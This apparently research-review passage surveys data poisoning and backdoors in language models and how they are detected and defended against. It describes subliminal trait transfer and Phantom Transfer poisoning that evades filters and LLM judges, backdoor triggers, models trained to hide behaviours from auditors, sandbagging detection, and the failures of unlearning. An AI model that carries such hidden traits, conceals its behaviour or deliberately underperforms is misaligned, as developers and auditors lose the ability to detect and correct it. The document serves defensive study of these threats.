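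Data attribution doesn't always detect unsafe training examples better than a text classifier. In *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025), attribution found examples that had taught models to comply with harmful requests, and models retrained without them were safer. But on one of the two test sets, a ready-made classifier of harmful text did better. The researchers explained this by the set's close resemblance to the classifier's training data.

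The main limitation of attribution is that someone must first see the bad output. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has nothing to trace, so it is more useful for cleaning up after an attack than for preventing one.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read every training example and flag anything suspicious, including content that no list of forbidden words would cover. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with a simple filter that flags words much more common in the suspect data than in a reference set. The model, GPT-5.1-mini, first looked for suspicious themes in a sample of 1,000 examples, then went through the whole set and removed examples that matched those themes.

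The word filter and the judge both caught all the examples in an older backdoor attack whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The word filter had no false positives on that dataset, while the judge flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger, some of which were objectionable for other reasons. On a separate clean dataset, the false positive rates were 3.6% for the word filter and 7.8% for the judge. At that rate, the judge would wrongly flag almost 20 million documents in the 250-million-document corpus.

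The judge outperformed the word filter on subtler poison, but only when it had detailed information about the attack. Draganov and colleagues gave it a full description of the attack and tested it on a dataset about Israeli dishes that other researchers had designed to change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The judge caught every poisoned example with no false positives, while the word filter caught none. With a similar description and the codebook, a GPT-5 judge also removed all 1,035 examples that carried a hidden code and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. No real defender would have so much information, so these results are closer to an upper limit than to an expected detection rate.

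An attacker can also exploit a judge's errors. The review *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that language models used as judges have systematic biases and can be manipulated.

Even a perfect check of each example can miss the examples' combined effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples, which sometimes failed to produce the backdoor. Adding clean examples with the same task and format made the backdoor reliable. Poisoned examples alone don't show whether the bad behaviour goes with the trigger or with the task in general. Clean examples show that it goes with the trigger, because they contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training on it separately could therefore see nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch into the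 full dataset.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

All these filters depend on poison leaving some sign in the text or in the way a model processes it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data with no mention of it, an effect they call subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, so a judge reading the remaining lists would find only numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", which starts as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

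The shared starting point of teacher and student helps explain this. Let $\delta$ be the small change in parameters that would give the student the teacher's trait, and let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the student's outputs on the training inputs change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student trains to match them with half the squared error as its loss and a learning rate of $\eta$, its first step is $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$. Multiplying this by $\delta$ shows whether the step points towards the teacher:

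$$\delta \cdot \big(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whether the training inputs are essays or lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) cite in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. The proof covers only one small step, so it does not guarantee that the trait will appear after a full round of fine-tuning.

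The argument also does not hold if the two models start from different parameters, because a change that produces the trait in one need not produce it in the other. Consistent with this, Draganov and colleagues report that the effect almost disappeared when Cloud and colleagues trained the open model Qwen on data from GPT-4o.

Even between matching models, the effect is fragile. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Nief and colleagues found that transmission was strongest with a moderate number of additional parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9%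 when the researchers left them out. The original model named it in 8.9%.

Ordinary prose can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu had a teacher model that preferred dolphins paraphrase unrelated text, and checked that the paraphrases were faithful. Training a student model on the paraphrases increased how often it named dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, or by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the teacher's preference. The student was again the same model as the teacher. The researchers suggest recording which model produced a dataset and testing that model for unwanted traits, since inspecting the text is not enough.

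Attribution does not depend on what the text means, so it might succeed where reading fails, but its results were uneven in one study. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three attribution methods on number lists and three open models. For one model and a preference for dogs, training on the 30% of lists that the best method ranked highest had the full effect, while training on the lowest-ranked lists left the preference below its original level. For elephants, the same method separated the lists much less clearly, and on one of the other models most results for whole lists were no better than chance. Ignoring individual numbers during training worked better than deleting whole lists, perhaps because only a few numbers in each list carry the signal.

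Attribution also requires knowing which trait to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can shift towards traits other than the teacher's own, so a test for one trait can miss a change in another. Egan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having one teacher generate data for several tasks and training a copy of the student on each dataset. They then looked for the change in parameters that all the copies shared. This revealed hidden animal preferences without any hint of what they were. However, the method always returns some shared change, even without a hidden trait, so someone still has to examine what the change does.

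### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues extended subliminal learning to work between different models, so an attacker doesn't need access to the model the victim plans to fine-tune. In their attack, called Phantom Transfer, they used Alpaca, a standard set of 52,000 instructions, and told a teacher model to answer briefly and with love for a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns, including "Parliament" and "sterling". A GPT-5.1-mini judge, which was told the target, rated each remaining answer three times. They kept only the answers in which it never detected any positive feeling, which left what looked like a dataset for teaching brevity.

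Most of the models the researchers fine-tuned on this data still developed a preference for the target, even when the teacher was a different model. GPT-4.1, for instance, acquired preferences from Google's Gemma 3. The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target when asked for its favourites. The first column of results is for a control in which the researchers removed 10% of the examples at random. The next column is for a judge that had a full description of the attack. After training on clean data, the rates were close to zero.

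| Target | Random removal | After the informed judge | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Joseph Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure is based on 50 questions, so small differences mean little. The judge given the description caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and a judge without it caught at most 1.2%, less than the 7.8% it flagged in clean data. These rates are low partly because the attackers had already used the same judge model to remove the examples it noticed. The low rates are therefore less surprising than the attack's success with the remaining data.

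Paraphrasing every answer with another model more than halved the attack's success in GPT-4.1 Mini for three of the four targets, though the paper calls the reductions "marginal". Success rose for the fourth target, the United Kingdom. Spectral signatures made little difference. Even a classifier trained on examples of the poison itself was right only about 30% of the time when choosing among clean data and the four targets, where guessing would give 20%. Filtering with this classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely but none of the others.

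Draganov and colleagues think different models may learn the same loose associations in pretraining, for example between a turn of phrase and a country. A teacher model could then leave traces in its text that an unrelated student model picks up. Open-ended requests, which give the teacher more freedom in its wording, produced poisoned data with a much stronger effect than narrower requests did. But they have not identified the features responsible.

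None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data consistently stopped the attack, not even the judge that had been told how it worked. Filters are still useful, because the word filter and the judge caught all of the "BadMagick" poison, and an attacker who has to avoid them can't use the easiest methods. The result matters most to developers who fine-tune on text from a model they don't control, because text that passes these checks may still be unsafe.

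It is less clear whether an outsider could use the attack on a large corpus. The datasets in the main experiments consisted entirely of poison. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the proportion of poison, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. The results may differ because this attack has no trigger, so every clean answer counteracts the hidden preference. Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned their open models with LoRA, and given the finding by Nief and colleagues, it is unclear whether the attack would work with full fine-tuning. They did not formally test whether human readers could spot the poison.

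Neither line of research shows that a hidden signal can plant a particular falsehood, and a fondness for Britain is a preference rather than a false statement. The closest evidence is in *Winter Soldier*, where Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) made a language model learn a secret sequence by poisoning less than 0.005% of its pretraining data. The sequence appeared nowhere in that data, so a search for it would have found nothing. They left other model designs and later training for future work. Planting a false medical claim this way could also be much harder, because the claim would have to compete with accurate text, which a secret sequence does not.

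## Whether a poisoned model shows that it was poisoned

Some poisoned data gets past every filter, and many companies never see the data behind the models they use. These companies can check only the finished model, either by asking it about its own behaviour or by looking for signs of poisoning in its internal activity and answers.

### Asking the model about itself

Mirjalili's flashcard comparison assumes that a poisoned model can't tell that anything is wrong. Betley and colleagues studied a related question in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models to show certain behaviours and found that the models could describe them, even though no training example had done so.

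In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments on open models. They fine-tuned one model to prefer gambles to safe payments, another to write insecure code, and a third to steer its conversation partner into saying a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The answers matched the behaviour 100% of the time for gambling and 82% to 85% of the time for insecure code. For the secret word, they matched 56% to 72% of the time, depending on the word and the fine-tuning method.

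These answers may not require the model to examine itself. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the effect by adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. A vector that pushes the model towards risk could change both which gambles it chooses and how it answers questions about risk. There is some evidence that models can examine themselves, however. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same data, and that their predictions adapted when the behaviour changed.

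A backdoor is a harder test because the behaviour is absent from ordinary conversations, even those in which someone asks about it. Betley and colleagues reported that models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor without seeing the trigger. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes another attempt at one of their backdoor tasks, using new models that learned to take risks only when the trigger was present. These models did worse than the originals.

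Naming the trigger is harder still. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, attribute this to the reversal curse, the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" to fail when asked what B is. Their fine-tuning loss for one example shows how this applies to a backdoor:

$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid c,\, r_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, including the trigger; $r_t$ is the next token of the response; and $r_{<t}$ is the response so far. The model receives the trigger only as input, so training rewards it for what it writes after the trigger, but never for writing the trigger itself.

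One remedy is to add reversed copies of the training examples, in which the model sees the response and has to produce the prompt. According to Shen and colleagues, this helped Betley and colleagues' larger models name simple triggers. It barely helped the two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, that Shen's team poisoned with more complex backdoors. Shen's team scored each guess by its overlap with the true trigger, from 0 for no match to 1 for an exact match. The average score for the best of 200 guesses rose only from 0 to 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

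### Training a model to name its trigger

Shen and colleagues then added a stage of training by trial and error. The model proposes a trigger, and the researchers add it to ten requests and check how often the bad behaviour appears. If $A$ is that share and $\Lambda$ is a score between 0 and 1 that favours short triggers, the reward is

$$R = \frac{A\,(1+\Lambda)}{2}$$

A short guess that does nothing gets no reward, because $A$ is zero. Good guesses are rare at first, so the researchers stored them and reused them in later rounds. In one test without this step, the reward levelled off at about 0.3, even though the model had proposed the right trigger 13 times.

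The method worked on all five backdoors in the main experiments, which included complying with harmful requests, writing insecure code and producing gibberish. The average overlap for the best of five guesses rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.00. The gibberish backdoor scored lowest. Its trigger was one character repeated ten times, and the model proposed five repetitions, which also worked. In four of the five cases, the reward stayed near zero and then jumped.

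To use this method, a developer needs to know what the attack makes the model do and to have the poisoned dataset, because the extra training failed unless reversal training on that dataset came first. The main experiments included only models with backdoors, so they don't show what a clean model would propose. The insecure-code model often suggested ordinary phrases that nobody had planted but that still made it write vulnerable code, and a clean model might do the same.

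### Adapters that report behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have different known behaviours. They then trained a single set of additional parameters, called an adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. A tester can attach the adapter to a new model built from Llama 3.3 70B without knowing what behaviour to look for.

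The researchers tried the adapter on nine models that had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. Reading the fine-tuning data might not reveal such an attack, because the harmful part is encrypted. They condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses per model and repeated this five times. The right behaviour was among the guesses 57.8% of the time, and appeared at least once for seven of the nine models. The adapter's reports included the harmful compliance but not the cipher that triggered it.

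The adapter also reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate, especially on the original model, where many of the reported behaviours came from the adapter's own training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. The adapter always detected a model that slipped French phrases into its English answers, but never one that switched to French after a trigger. Across all eight models, 59% of the adapter's answers described a distinctive behaviour that the model did not have.

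Kutsyk and Zieliński instead trained a separate adapter for each model, using the model's fine-tuning data. They measured how the model's internal activity on that data differed from its activity on ordinary prompts. The adapter keeps the activity close to this difference while the model answers questions about itself. A description counted as correct if it gave the behaviour, even without the trigger. The average model gave at least one correct description in five attempts for 66% of questions, compared with 39% with Shenoy's adapter. False descriptions fell to 29% of answers.

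The reports seem to depend on what the model has learned, since they improved as the backdoor grew stronger. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained adapters for five saved copies of the French-switching model. At most 8% of questions got a correct description while the backdoor was weak, but more than half did once it worked most of the time. An adapter that only repeated the training data should have done well from the start.

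### Comparing a false fact with the truth

Training adjusts a single set of parameters and does not record which document each fact came from. A model that has learned a false fact therefore checks its answer with the same parameters that produced it, and has no separate, protected copy of the truth to compare it with. If every passage in the training data about an obscure drug was false, the model never learned a correct version.

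This argument is weaker when the model has also learned the truth. In the earlier formula for $k$ false and $m$ correct passages, the correct ending keeps a probability of $m/(k+m)$, so the same parameters can hold both versions. Other facts the model has learned may also conflict with the false one, as with the false law of gravity that Slocum and colleagues' probe detected.

More direct evidence comes from a model that Kutsyk and Zieliński fine-tuned only on wrong answers to trivia questions, such as that the capital of Latvia is Paris. Without an adapter, the model never correctly described this habit when asked. When they attached their adapter to it, a language model acting as judge classified 420 of its 500 answers as general admissions, such as "I tend to say things that are not true". Independent raters accepted only about 30% of such classifications across the models they checked,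 so the real number is probably much lower. Still, some of the answers suggest that the model still distinguished true answers from false ones.

But this model had learned a habit of giving absurd answers, which could stand out even if it retained none of the right ones. A planted medical claim would be a single plausible falsehood that fits with the rest of what the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to that, and their models usually kept asserting the false facts when challenged. Traces of earlier knowledge can therefore sometimes help a tester, but the model may have nothing to compare with a plausible claim about an obscure subject.

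### Probes on internal activity

An outsider with access to the parameters can examine the model without relying on its answers. At each layer, a language model turns the input into a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe looks for a direction $u$ in these activations that separates two kinds of input, then gives a new input $x$ the score

$$s(x) = h(x) \cdot u$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations, usually at the last token. A high score means that the input resembles one of the two kinds.

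*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with known backdoors. Their probes detected when a model was about to misbehave, although the examples used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. A probe scores one input at a time, so someone who checks a model before release still has to supply an input that sets off the backdoor. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, when an attacker may supply the trigger.

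Other studies gave the probe labelled sets of clean and triggered inputs. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a known trigger. They separated the activations into individual features and used these to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones with near-perfect F1 scores. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch, so disabling them might not remove the backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes similar work with probes that also needed labelled inputs.

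Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried to do without known triggers. They took a second model that they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts would almost never include a trigger, so the second model should learn the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and looks for the largest differences:

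$$d(x) = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \big\rVert$$

The sum is over the layers $\ell$. Prompts that contain the trigger should score highest, but prompts on a related subject should also score above average and give the tester a clue.

The researchers used this score to rank 518 groups of prompts for each of eight models with backdoors. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the rankings scored 0.40 to 0.91, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. These scores aren't detection rates, because the method lists suspicious prompts and doesn't determine whether a model is poisoned. Haselhorst and colleagues also made the test easier by deliberately including a few groups related to the triggers, on the assumption that any large collection would contain some. A tester whose collection had nothing close to the trigger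 would probably learn much less.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester trying to guess a five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would face more than $10^{22}$ possible sequences. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that narrows the search by extracting training data from the model.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, then lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduced whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. A model that can't name its trigger when asked may therefore still print it when it recites memorised text. The scanner collects the phrases that recur in this output, breaks them into candidate triggers and adds each candidate $x$ to a few ordinary prompts $p$. It ranks the candidates by

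$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\big]$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. Lower scores are more suspicious. The first term is low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the next tokens become unusually predictable, and the third when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

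Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 that repeated a fixed hostile phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It missed the others because the trigger was not among the recurring phrases or did not rank in the top ten. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with such a small sample, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

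The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But responses to similar phrases can disappear with further training on clean data, as they did in Pythia. An attacker could also deliberately train them away, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. They concentrated on fixed triggers, so a backdoor that responds to a topic or writing style might escape detection.

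The method also relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. All the backdoors in the test came from fine-tuning, where poisoned examples make up a much larger share of the data than in pretraining. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation when they tried the method on their own backdoor. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the scanner does not work on proprietary models, because it needs the model's files.

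The search works without a description of the attack, but the final test is designed to detect a particular kind of harm. One version measures whether the answers become alike, and the other counts security flaws in code. A backdoor that made a model give varied but false medical answers would need a third version, and someone would have to decide which answers were false.

### Auditing a model through its answers

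A behavioural audit is closer to what an ordinary customer could do. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and trained them not to reveal it when asked directly. An AI agent then questioned each model using different tools. The most effective tools used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts.

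Shenoy and colleagues compared their adapter with earlier tools on the same models. The agent made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any of them was right, so a successful audit could include nine wrong guesses. Its success rate was 59% with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that examined the model's internals. All 56 models had something to find, so these figures don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model.

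Sheshadri and colleagues found that audits worked better on models trained on synthetic documents than on models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. False web pages are more like the synthetic documents than the demonstrations, which is mildly encouraging for anyone looking for planted claims. But training models more strongly not to confess made the audits harder, and a rare trigger would be even harder to find through conversation.

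### Planted backdoors and unknown ones

Researchers plant backdoors because they can't measure a detection rate without knowing the right answer. The next table shows who altered the models in each test, what is known about false alarms, and what a tester would need.

| Test | Who altered the models | False alarms | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger training, Shen and colleagues | The same researchers | Main experiments had no clean models | Parameters, poisoned data and knowledge of the attack's effect |
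| Separate adapters, Kutsyk and Zieliński | The same researchers and other teams | 29% of answers described a false behaviour | Parameters and fine-tuning data |
| Activation matching, Haselhorst and colleagues | The same researchers for four backdoors, others for four | Gives a ranking instead of a verdict | Parameters and a clean reference model |
| Trigger scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues | The same researchers for 45 of 47 | None in 13 clean models | Model files |
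| Audits with the adapter, Shenoy and colleagues | The AuditBench team, which shares three members | Audit set had no clean models | Parameters and an adapter for the same original model |

A detector may perform worse on other models than on those its developers tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival detectors on their own models and found lower detection rates than the original papers had reported. One, ICLScan, caught about 42% of the backdoored Llama models and none of the smaller Qwen ones, even though the researchers had given it an exact description of what the backdoor did. Their own scanner caught 83% of the Llama models and 67% of the Qwen ones. But they had developed it while studying the same kinds of backdoor, so another team might find lower rates for it too.

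A positive result is easier to trust than a negative one. Anyone can try a reconstructed trigger and see whether the model's output changes, although a phrase that makes bad code more common is weaker evidence than one that produces a fixed hostile sentence. When a scanner finds nothing, the model may be clean, or it may have a kind of backdoor that nobody has built a test for. A scanner that detects 87% of deliberately planted test backdoors won't necessarily detect 87% of unknown ones.

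Haselhorst and colleagues also used their method to look for censorship of sensitive political topics in a released version of Qwen2.5, a behaviour that nobody had planted for an experiment. The relevant prompts ranked well above chance, with a score of 0.54 compared with 0.16 for a random order. This shows that the method can work outside deliberately altered models, but the researchers already suspected what they would find.

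The UK AI Security Institute ran a blind test on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) rather than backdoors. One team trained models to hide their abilities, and another tried to identify them. None of the ten detection methods did so reliably, according to Shenoy and colleagues, who later tried an adapter on two of the models. It reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviours. But the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, and they used an adapter trained on other sandbagging models because it did better on this test. The adapter also failed to describe the specific behaviour, so they counted any report of sandbagging as a detection.

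## Defences that do not depend on finding the poison

A developer who has found no poison can't be sure there is none. One defence is to train the model in a way that limits how much any small group of examples can change it, whether or not they are poisoned. Another is to modify the trained model to try to remove whatever an attacker put there.

### A vote among separate models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ non-overlapping parts, trains one classifier on each part and predicts the class with the most votes. A hash of each example's contents decides which part it goes into, so inserting or deleting one example doesn't move the others and affects only one classifier. At worst, that classifier's vote switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes.

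If $n_c$ classifiers vote for the winning class $c$ and $n_{c'}$ for another class $c'$, the answer is certain to survive this many insertions or deletions:

$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + t_{c'}\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here $t_{c'}$ is 1 if $c'$ would win a tie against $c$ and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 160 of 250 models vote for the winner and 70 for the runner-up. The lead is 90, so 45 changes could at most produce a tie at 115 votes each. The answer therefore survives 45 changes if ties go to the original winner, or 44 if they go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may have a different hash and be assigned to another part. The guarantee therefore covers 22 altered examples under either tie rule.

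The developer calculates this from the data at hand, which may already contain poison. The guarantee still holds because it covers removing poisoned examples as well as adding them. If an attacker inserted no more than $\bar{\rho}$ examples, the clean data would have produced the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data.

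### The cost in accuracy and computing

Each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. The next table shows the effect for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test pictures still had a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Average accuracy of one | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
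|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of classifiers, $k/2$, so a large guarantee requires many classifiers. But adding more makes each one weaker, and weaker classifiers disagree more often, which narrows the lead. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 classifiers to 250 lowered both the accuracy and the typical guarantee. Even the best guarantee, nine pictures, is far below the 500 that Schwarzschild and colleagues poisoned in their tests on the same dataset. An attack larger than the guarantee may still fail, but its failure is no longer guaranteed.

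Training is fairly quick because each classifier uses so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 classifiers took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 1,000 took about five hours. The extra computation continues after training, since every classifier has to process every new picture.

The method works much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each classifier can then learn from all the pictures without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 classifiers, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels.

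Later researchers tried to get stronger guarantees from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several classifiers. Further gains of this kind may be small. If a classifier needs $n$ examples to learn a task, a dataset of $N$ examples supports at most $N/n$ useful classifiers, and their vote tolerates at most about $N/2n$ changes. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible, no defence can improve on such voting by more than a constant factor. Stronger guarantees would then have to come mainly from models that need fewer examples.

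### Voting on generated text

Language models pretrained on general text need few examples to learn a new task, but their outputs are harder to combine in a vote than those of a classifier, which are limited to a few labels. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has $50{,}000^{100}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so several models can produce the same advice in different words and split the vote.

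Voting on one token at a time avoids this but creates other problems. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine have not changed. Every model must also wait for the result of each vote before continuing. Voting would take even more resources in pretraining, because the developer would have to train hundreds of language models, each on a fraction of the corpus.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied voting to later training instead. They distinguished between guaranteeing that no token in the output changes and guaranteeing that an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. The second is easier to guarantee because harmless changes in wording don't violate it.

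They tested the defence on an agent that chooses among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have needed to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. This comparison doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by splitting the data, which would require a model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150. Training only the last three layers cut the response time to about a sixth of that, but accuracy fell to 54% and the guaranteed minimum for the median request fell to 163 changed examples.

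The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could be present in every voter.

Free text is much harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker trained groups of 20 models on human preferences between answers. Basic voting guaranteed about the first six tokens of an answer on average against one changed example, but half a token or less against nine. Adding run-off elections raised the guarantee with nine changed examples to about one token.

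The same groups resisted a real attack much better than guaranteed. With 10% of the preference data poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models but at most 5.8% on a group. That much poison reaches all 20 models, so no guarantee applies, and an attacker who designed the poison with voting in mind might succeed more often.

Other recent guarantees address different problems. He and colleagues (2025) used random changes to text to certify models against backdoors, and Bose and colleagues (2025) studied poison that arrives while a model is still learning. Ghitu and Wicker, who cite both, know of no earlier guarantee for generated text against poisoned training data.

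### Early attempts at removal

Most developers train one model and may learn of a problem only after training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one kind of backdoor, which made a model write code with security flaws, stayed active after training that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

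According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could also survive supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. One likely reason is that developers who don't know the trigger find only prompts that resemble it, so the model learns to ignore those prompts but still responds to the real trigger.

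A developer who has identified the poisoned examples can try machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. They used an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on film reviews.

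None of the methods consistently matched retraining without the poison. Continuing to train on the clean data worked well against an attack that lowered general accuracy. In the worst case, the attack had reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, and further training raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But further training usually failed against targeted attacks such as gradient matching. Reversing the training steps on the poisoned examples helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. Against the attack on general accuracy, reversing these steps left the classifier no more accurate than guessing.

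Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poison may move the parameters farther than ordinary examples do, so that undoing it takes more steps than the budget allows. It may also move them in directions that clean data do not affect. Linear regression shows how this could happen. For a clean example $x$ with answer $y$, the gradient of half the squared error is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta \cdot x - y)^2 = (\theta \cdot x - y)\,x$$

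so each training step moves $\theta$ along $x$. If the poison has shifted $\theta$ in a direction $u$ for which $u \cdot x = 0$ in every clean example, no amount of clean training will undo the shift. Koh and Liang's attack made use of similar directions. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested both explanations only in simple linear models. *MUBox* (2025), a later comparison of unlearning methods on an image classifier, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting.

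A more basic problem is that even full retraining fails when only part of the poison has been found, because the remaining poison restores the backdoor (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). A developer who found 700 of 1,000 poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus would leave 300, more than the 250 that were enough for the gibberish backdoor.

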